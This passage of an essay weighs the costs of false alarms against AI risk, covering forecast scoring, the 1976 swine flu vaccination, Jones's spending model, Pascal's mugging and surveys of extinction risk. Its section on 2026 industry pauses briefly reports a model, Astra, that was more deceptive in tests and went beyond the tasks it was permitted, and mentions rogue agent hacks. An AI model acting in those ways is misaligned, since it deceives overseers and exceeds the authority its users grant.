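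Readers should therefore discount a company's warning, but they can easily discount it too much. A motive to exaggerate weakens the warning as evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety. Companies also have reasons to play danger down, since alarming claims can bring regulation and frighten customers. And some warnings cost the company money. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public for two months and gave up whatever it would have earned from selling it widely. That sacrifice was smaller than it looks, because the selected partners were valuable customers and the free credits introduced them to the product.

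Other people who warn about AI have no product to promote. Hinton left Google before speaking freely, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. They may enjoy the attention, and former insiders can make the same mistakes as their old colleagues, but a wish to sell models does not explain their warnings. In the case of Mythos, the AI Security Institute's tests gave outsiders better evidence than a guess about Anthropic's motives.

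### Does progress protect a warner?

Some people who expect very powerful AI soon think that a missed date will do little lasting harm to their credibility. Unlike the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", who found no wolf, people who hear warnings about AI see more capable models every few months. If someone predicts very powerful AI by 2027 and the year passes with AI far stronger than before, listeners may conclude that the forecaster was wrong about the date but right about the direction.

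This is a good defence of claims about what AI will be able to do, but a weaker defence of claims about harm, because each strong model that causes no disaster is mildly reassuring. It also fails if progress stalls, when people who gave warnings are most likely to need it. The case of GPT-2 also suggests that people don't remember warnings this way. Language models have improved enormously since 2019, but critics' standard joke is still OpenAI's caution over that model.

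Another reply is that listeners should judge warners over many forecasts. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a boy shouts that there is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. The villagers find none and call him an alarmist whose probabilities are wrong. When he shouts again, some stay in bed, and no wolf comes. But if his figure is right, there is about an even chance that he will shout 14 times without a wolf appearing. The chance of such a run falls below 5 per cent only at 59 shouts.

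Forecasters often score predictions by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), then averaging the squares. Lower scores are better. The table shows scores for four watchers over 100 nights with five wolves.

| What the watcher says | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50% every night | 0.250 |
| 0% every night | 0.050 |
| 5% every night | 0.0475 |
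| 20% on 20 nights (four wolves), 1.25% on the other 80 (one wolf) | 0.042 |

The first watcher does far worse than the rest, so scoring quickly exposes gross exaggeration. It takes much longer to separate the sceptic who always says zero from the boy who says 5 per cent. The sceptic scores better on every quiet night and still has about a 12 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 nights. Someone who can tell dangerous nights from ordinary ones gets the best score, and villagers should value that skill more than calm or caution.

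This kind of scoring works better for warnings about wolves or weather than for warnings about extinction, which offers no repeated trials to learn from. But if a warner also gives dates and probabilities for nearer events, such as AI passing a given test or an agent escaping its test environment, listeners can score those forecasts. A good record on them shows that the warner's estimates deserve attention, though in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no clear link with estimates of the long-term danger.

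Few of the public will do this arithmetic, so some argue that warners should adapt to listeners who count false alarms. Roulston and Smith's higher threshold is one way to adapt, but it means staying silent about dangers that justify action. Mackie's advice is less demanding. A company that lifts a precaution can explain which test led it to do so, and a forecaster whose predicted date has passed can explain what went wrong, as the AI Futures Project did when it graded its predictions for 2025.

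## What do false alarms cost in money, attention and delayed benefits?

A company that explains why it lifted a precaution may keep its listeners' trust, but it cannot recover the money and time the precaution took. These losses are part of c, the cost of a false alarm in the threshold formula, so people who leave any of them out will set their action threshold too low.

### What goes into c

The water utility's manager put the cost of disconnecting her pumps at $100,000, mostly for overtime. That is too low if her crews would otherwise have spent the two weeks mending leaks, because it leaves out the lost water. Similarly, an AI company that moves engineers to security work loses whatever they would have built. If the precaution delays a useful product or a medical treatment, customers and patients bear much of the loss, which never appears in the company's accounts.

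False alarms cost more when a rule stays in force after the reason for it has gone. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the danger is real. If researchers show after two years that there is no danger and the government repeals the rule at once, the false alarm costs $20 million, and the threshold probability of danger for adopting the rule is 2 per cent. If repeal takes another ten years, the cost is $120 million and the threshold is 12 per cent. An expiry date in the rule would keep the cost nearer to $20 million.

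Rules may also favour firms that can afford to comply. A $5 million audit takes 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion, but a quarter of the revenue of one that earns $20 million, so a rule that imposes the same fixed cost on every firm tends to close the market to newcomers. Ioan Marc Jones (2026) writes in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, that when AI companies call for regulation, people start to suspect them of planning to raise their rivals' costs. But a rule that burdens only the established product opens the market. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, point out that the artificial sweetener saccharin had deterred companies from developing costlier alternatives until regulators acted against it.

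### Forty million injections

One of the best-documented false alarms began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Flu scientists had seen new strains appear at the end of one season and return as epidemics in the next, and every new strain they knew of had caused a major epidemic. In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, saying that one ought to "gamble on the side of caution".

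The gamble looked sensible on the figures he had. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented all of a similar financial loss, then even without counting the lives saved, $135 million was worth spending whenever the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 per cent.

The pandemic never came. By mid-December health officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people, so officials suspended the programme after about 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner report that the federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and state and local agencies about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, which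 probably cost another $100 million in compensation and legal work.

With the final cost of about $225 million, the threshold rises to just under 6 per cent. If vaccinating a fifth of the population would have prevented only a fifth of the harm, the threshold would be 29 per cent, although more people would probably have been vaccinated if the flu had begun to spread. The officials had underestimated the cost, c, and overestimated how much of the harm they could prevent.

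One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Manufacturing would have cost nearly as much, but storing the vaccine would have avoided the injuries and the lawsuits. The committee never properly discussed the idea. There was a serious objection to it, since in the 1957 pandemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. But there were also signs that the virus was mild. When British researchers infected six volunteers, four developed minor symptoms and the other two had none.

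Hansen and Tickner conclude that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong. This seems fair for making the vaccine, but less so for giving it to millions of people before any new outbreak. The spending also brought benefits, including a national disease-tracking system and much better knowledge of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and these should be subtracted from c.

### Four cases out of 88

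Critics of regulation often say that governments make such mistakes all the time. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless precautions. They counted a case as a false positive, their term for a false alarm, only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist.

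| How they classified the case | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk that critics had defined too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false positives were saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. The government responded to the blight by having farmers plant extra maize in 1971, but the disease did far less damage that year than officials had feared. Starting in 1977, American products containing saccharin had to carry a warning. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but apparently by a mechanism that does not operate in people.

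Food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects with radiation, shows how a false alarm can linger. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The World Health Organization declared the technique safe in 1981, and regulators began to approve it for more foods, but shoppers remained reluctant to buy irradiated food. Irradiating 10 per cent of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year, by an official estimate. Food companies could also prevent contamination through better hygiene, which made the loss smaller.

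Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced. Their review shows that people who complain of overreaction are often wrong about the science, since nearly a third of the risks they called imaginary were real. But its count of 4 false positives in 88 cases cannot be used to estimate how often precautions are needless, because the cases came from critics' lists, not from a sample of all precautions. Proof of safety is also so hard to obtain that few alarms could ever qualify as false. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing it.

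Their classification also depends on whether a risk existed, but a government can overreact to a real risk, so it doesn't show whether the precaution did more good than harm. Hansen and Tickner counted only government action, so they left out the scare over the MMR vaccine, which led many British parents to refuse vaccination for their children. Most precautions against dangerous AI have so far been voluntary decisions by companies, so Hansen and Tickner's definition would miss nearly all of those that proved needless.

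### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think AI alarms do the most harm by drawing attention away from other problems. Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, breaches of copyright and deepfakes that subvert elections need urgent legislation. He cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who says that claims about existential threats may create a convenient smokescreen for such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball adds that talk of an AI "going rogue" shifts responsibility away from the company that failed to contain it. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* similarly called narratives about existential risk "not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial).

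*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested part of this claim. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone consistent.

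The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested.

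| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Difference | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only sign of distraction is a fall in perceived impact in the May experiment, which was just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The larger June experiment did not repeat it, and its published figures imply that a fall of more than about a fifth of a point is unlikely. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

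A few frightening headlines do not seem to make people care less about deepfakes. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes made a weaker claim in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

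The experiments measured what people thought minutes after reading, but Ball and Stilgoe are mainly concerned with legislation and public debate. A reader can worry about two dangers at once, but parliamentary committees have limited time and research councils have limited money. Talk of extinction might divert time and money from present harms, or it might persuade governments to spend more of both on AI in general. To find out, someone would have to count bills, hearings and grants on each subject before and after extinction became front-page news in 2023, and nobody seems to have done this.

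Worried people may also lose public attention by warning about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, while concern rises when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and harm to mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want stricter control of AI for any reason may waste money by leading with extinction.

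### Lives lost while waiting

Some people who favour rapid progress, including the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, argue that delay causes deaths. If advanced AI will cure diseases, they reason, a pause is to blame for every death from those diseases while it lasts.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then result in 20 million more deaths, equal to 0.25 per cent of the 8 billion people alive. If we count only those people, and count every life equally, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.25 percentage points.

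In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12 per cent, and the median worried participant put it at 20 per cent. On these assumptions, the sceptic should oppose the year's delay, because it would lose more lives than removing the whole risk would save. The worried participant should support the delay if it would remove just one-eightieth of the risk. Barnett's side can argue that the delay would do more harm if AI would also greatly extend healthy life, because an old person who died during the pause would then lose far more than a few years.

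The Stanford economist Charles Jones considered an AI that would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carry a one-time risk, at the start, of killing everyone. He found that if the AI also reduced mortality, people should accept fairly large risks to get it. He describes this earlier work in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

But that calculation assumes a choice between taking the risk and going without the AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of Jones's earlier model written for non-economists, adds the option of pausing to work on safety, and allows the economy to grow without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting high risks. Someone might reasonably prefer a 10 per cent chance of extinction to never having the cures. But if a two-year pause would halve that risk, it would save an expected 400 million lives and lose 40 million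 to the delay.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much safety it would add, which nobody has measured, and on how soon AI would produce cures. Ball reports that drug developers are incredulous at a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. New drugs also need years of clinical trials, which could continue during a pause in training AI models. A short pause at one company would probably delay very few cures, but a worldwide halt lasting decades could lead to many preventable deaths, even on modest assumptions about AI's benefits.

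### How much would be too much?

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead and estimates how much a country should spend to make it safer. He starts from the $10 million value that American government agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. He also notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

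If s is the share of income a country spends on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the remaining risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, so the country should spend a little under 2 per cent of its GDP.

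Jones's full model gives much higher figures. In his central case, there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The country should then spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. The table shows how this figure changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

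| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain quantity at random from a range. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third, it was usually zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, far above what it spends now. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue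 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, even if governments ignore the distant future.

With the other assumptions of the central case unchanged, Jones's approximate formula implies that some spending is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about a third of 1 per cent, so these results do not require a high estimate of the risk. They depend heavily on how much spending reduces the risk, and Jones has no data on that. If spending were five times less effective than in the central case, the best amount would be zero. He also counts only forgone consumption as a cost. If the spending slowed the arrival of useful AI or entrenched the largest companies, c would be higher than in his model and the best share lower.

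Ten years of precaution at 1 per cent of GDP would cost the United States over $3 trillion. If Jones's central estimate of the risk is right, there is a 99 per cent chance that no catastrophe would have happened even without that spending.

### What the 2026 pauses cost

AI companies have so far taken much smaller precautions. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This kind of training rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. The pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller-scale training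 and evaluations continued.

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Monitoring a task that uses $10 million of computing would therefore add about $2 million. Unlike the pause, this cost will continue for as long as the company keeps monitoring. Because the cost is proportional to the amount of computing, it should be fairer to small developers than a fixed fee.

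Anthropic had begun a larger reorganisation before the summer's incidents. From April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If each engineer costs $600,000 a year and the move lasted three months, their time cost about $22 million. The features they did not build may have been worth far more, or very little if customers hardly missed them.

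Anthropic admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, where the July incidents happened. It then spent more. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company became the second of the leading laboratories to disclose a temporary pause in some advanced training, which lasted several weeks.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October. In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged that safety involves "a trade-off". Customers lost a model that could have handled complex work with less supervision, but they could keep using the ones they had. A model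 that exceeds its instructions would have been worth less to them, so their loss was smaller than the sales OpenAI gave up.

None of these precautions is clearly a false alarm, since most followed real incidents or bad test results. They still give a rough idea of c, because a company pays for a precaution whether or not the danger is real. For a few weeks' pause at one firm, c seems low enough that a modest probability of serious harm would justify the pause.

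Multiplying these figures would not give the cost of a longer halt, because a two-week pause barely changes a company's position, but after six months its customers and researchers may have left for a rival. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that the Astra slowdown might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity, so there is little experience to draw on. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training at about the same time, so each probably lost less ground than it would have by pausing alone.

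## Do high stakes justify acting on any small probability?

A few weeks' pause at one company has a limited cost, but the loss it might prevent can look limitless. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a harm worth $100 billion, the action threshold is 1 per cent. If the harm is the death of all 8 billion people alive, and each life is valued at the $10 million that American agencies use, the threshold is one in 80 million. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites a conservative estimate by Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. Counting those lives lowers the threshold to one in 100 trillion. Nobody can honestly claim to be that sure that a new chatbot is harmless, so this reasoning would justify spending the $1 billion after any ambiguous sign of danger, or even without one.

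### The mugger who forgot his gun

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents this problem as a short dialogue, building on an idea Yudkowsky had named two years earlier. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over the next day. Pascal puts the chance of getting back ten times his 10 livres at 1 in 1,000. When the mugger offers 2,000 times as much, Pascal replies that such a payment is far less likely.

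The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers happy days of life instead of money. Pascal thinks 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be. He puts the chance that the mugger has the powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a million billion). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. At those odds the offer is worth an average of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

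The real Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because heaven would be an infinite reward, and a reader may blame the infinity for any odd conclusion. Bostrom's version uses only finite numbers. Its mugger gives no real evidence for his claim, and he names the reward after hearing the odds, so he can always make it large enough to outweigh them.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, basing the argument on plausible claims about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will change it. Häggström has a similar worry about crossing the street. He thinks doing so has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo led to the First World War.

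### Three ways to keep the wallet

Pascal could put a ceiling on how much any outcome matters. If no reward can be worth more than a trillion happy days, the mugger's best offer is worth a ten-thousandth of a day, so Pascal can refuse it. But near the ceiling, further gains and losses count for almost nothing. If someone's ceiling for losses were about a billion deaths, and a war had already killed a billion people, they would give up hardly anything to prevent a second billion deaths. Raising the ceiling avoids this result but also lets smaller probabilities justify action.

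Häggström could instead treat every probability below some line as zero. He would happily ignore a risk of 10⁻³⁰, but he finds it hard to say where the line should go. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He takes that very seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive. Any such line also fails when many people use it. If a million companies each ignore an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent.

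The same problem arises with much larger risks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would not halt AI development over an extinction risk below 2 per cent, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. After 35 releases, each with a 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than not.

Finally, Pascal could become more suspicious as the promise grows, as he did when the mugger offered 20,000 livres. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Bostrom's mugger never objects to that step. If Pascal's credence always falls faster than the promise rises, no promise is large enough to persuade him. But applied mechanically, this rule would also lead him to dismiss honest people. A scientist whose vaccine could save ten million lives would need evidence a million times stronger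 than one whose drug could save ten. Suspicion makes more sense when a promise takes no effort to make and nobody can check it.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations. This gives Pascal a reason to doubt the calculation that led him to hand over his wallet, but a small chance that it was right, multiplied by a vast reward, can still give a large expected value.

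### Ten per cent is not a mugging

People who want action on AI reply that the probabilities they have in mind are not tiny. Grace's group, AI Impacts, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

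Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited responded. In the 2023 round, Korzekwa and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but worried researchers within each group may still have been more likely to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also argues that the question's framing inflates the danger. The question covers more than extinction, so the 10 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

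The table compares these answers with other estimates. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the spread of the 2024 survey and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. The spread of the 2022 tournament comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in AI as Normal Technology. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes a new project in which AI systems do the forecasting.

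| Who | Event | Central estimate | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power | 10% | 1% to 25% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | near 0 to 1% |
| AI forecasters, 2026 | Deaths of about a billion people by 2050 | under 5% | not given |

Probability estimates are higher for milder events. In an MIT study, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe.

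Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 40 trillion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger, so a rule for ignoring tiny probabilities would not justify ignoring AI risk. But a probability can be too large to ignore and still too small to justify a given precaution. In Jones's central case, some spending is justified when the chance of extinction within ten years is above about a third of 1 per cent. Spread evenly to 2100, the superforecasters' figure is about 0.05 per cent a decade, well below that level, and the tournament experts' 3 per cent is about 0.4 per cent a decade, just above it.

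A single donor or researcher changes the risk by far less than these figures, so their efforts look more like a case of Pascal's mugging. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* answers that the case for such work is the same in principle as the case for voting, where one ballot rarely decides the result. This is a good answer if many small contributions together really do reduce the risk, but nobody has measured whether they do for AI.

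### A principle that forbids everything

Governments use the precautionary principle to deal with uncertain dangers. In its strong form, it requires regulators to act against a possible serious harm until someone proves that the activity is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that this rule forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries risks. A country that rejects nuclear power for fear of accidents may burn more coal, and a regulator who holds back a drug until its safety is certain leaves patients without treatment. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. He accepted the weaker claim that a lack of proof is no excuse for inaction, but that claim doesn't specify which action to take.

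A halt to AI research might prevent a loss of control, but it might also delay cures or give the lead to a less careful developer. Similarly, another stranger might reward Pascal just as much for keeping his wallet. When both options carry tiny chances of vast outcomes, the choice depends on a slight difference between two guesses.

Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities. Regulators should lean towards the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while still weighing the precaution's downsides. This works well when only one option could end in catastrophe. If publishing a model's weights might enable an epidemic and keeping them private would at worst slow some research, regulators can choose without knowing the odds. It works badly if Aaronson is right that humanity may need AI to survive other dangers, because then both restricting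 AI and allowing it could end in catastrophe, and regulators have to judge which catastrophe is more likely.

### Numbers without a method

Many people who state such odds admit they are guessing. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, who gives 10 to 20 per cent, says anyone who offers such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

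Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on guesses about the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. For example, astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur.

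Physicists on the Manhattan Project could similarly calculate whether an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, the danger Rudner had wondered about. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* praises their discipline in investigating until the evidence was good enough for the decision. Häggström is less impressed, because their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". AI researchers have less theory to work from. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, 2026) derives rough estimates by classifying the ways humanity might survive. The classification helps critics see where they disagree, but someone still has to judge how likely each way is.

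That leaves personal judgement, which people usually trust if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor show why a record is little help with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster may overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Telling the two apart with 95 per cent confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the squared-error rule.

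They also argue that a state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their probability estimates. In 2026 they republished the essay in AI as Normal Technology as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

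The 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay objects to the focus on extinction. It cites a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads, although billions might die. The study found it plausible, however, that an AI could wipe out humanity by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The essay argues that an AI able to take over factories for that purpose could also build more warheads. It recommends tracing plausible routes to catastrophe and adopting the ordinary safeguards that would block them. The objection undermines calculations that depend on 10¹⁶ future people, but it doesn't weaken the overall case for precaution, because catastrophes short of extinction are more probable than extinction.

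### The alien starship

If nobody can estimate a risk, it might be high. Scott Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He introduced it in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that no one can foresee the effects of AI and that society should "take the plunge". Alexander asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. No one would know what to expect, but no sensible person would conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

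He rejects three ways of rescuing the argument. The first is to say that inventions have never killed everyone, so the starting estimate of the risk should be near zero. He replies that each time evolution produced a more intelligent successor to an early human species, the successor wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a starting estimate near 100 per cent. The second is to list a hundred things the aliens might do and give each a 1 per cent chance, as though all were equally likely. The third is to assume that anything unproven is false, as some doctors did early in the Covid-19 pandemic when they said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people.

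Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, to say 50 per cent, has a similar defect to the list of a hundred. Dividing the future into "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't" gives one half, but splitting survival into "better off" and "worse off" may give one third. He doesn't rely on this rule for AI, though. He reached his estimate of 33 per cent by thinking about the subject, and he asks Cowen for a number with reasons behind it.

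Narayanan and Kapoor do not commit the crude form of the fallacy, because they never say that AI is safe. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and they leave the argument for a later essay. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Low forecasts raise a further problem. A reader of Hanania pointed out that the forecasters may be assuming governments will intervene, in which case their low numbers are no argument against intervention.

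### Precautions that work across the range

A risk modeller quoted by Marcus suggests starting from the decision, because a probability of doom matters only for the choices it would change. Suppose dangerous AI would do $10 trillion of harm, and informed estimates of its probability range from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The table gives invented figures, in billions of dollars, for four precautions. Better security has a negative net cost because it also prevents ordinary theft.

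| Precaution | Net cost | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Average gain at 0.1% | Average gain at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better security | −0.2 | 100 | +0.3 | +10.2 |
| Independent testing | 0.5 | 1,000 | +0.5 | +99.5 |
| One-year halt | 100 | 2,000 | −98 | +100 |
| Permanent ban | 5,000 | 10,000 | −4,990 | −4,000 |

People whose estimates differ a hundredfold can agree to adopt the first two precautions and reject the ban, and disagree only about the halt. On average, halting wastes $98 billion if the low estimate is right, and not halting loses $100 billion if the high one is, so a rule of minimising the worst possible regret barely favours a halt. Giving the two estimates equal weight puts the probability at 5.05 per cent and the average gain from halting at $1 billion, which a small change in any figure could wipe out.

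Nearly all of that average comes from the high estimate. This is why Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The average is still the right figure for a single decision about money, but anyone using it should spend most of their effort checking whether the high estimate deserves its weight.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. In the table, only better security meets that standard. Testing does not, since at a one-in-a-million risk it would cost $500 million to prevent $1 million of harm on average. The standard seems too strict, because it would also rule out fire insurance, which most householders expect to lose money on. And if the risk is 10 per cent, security alone would leave an average loss of $990 billion.

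An if-then commitment might bring the two sides closer on the halt. Suppose companies and governments could spend $1 billion building the means to halt together later, including ways to check on one another, and would halt only if the danger proved real. If the proof were sure to come in time, the preparation would gain $0.9 billion on average at the low estimate and $189 billion at the high one. If the proof had only a 50% chance of coming in time, it would lose a little on average at the low estimate and still gain $94 billion at the high one.

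## How can one tell bias from precaution in a live case?

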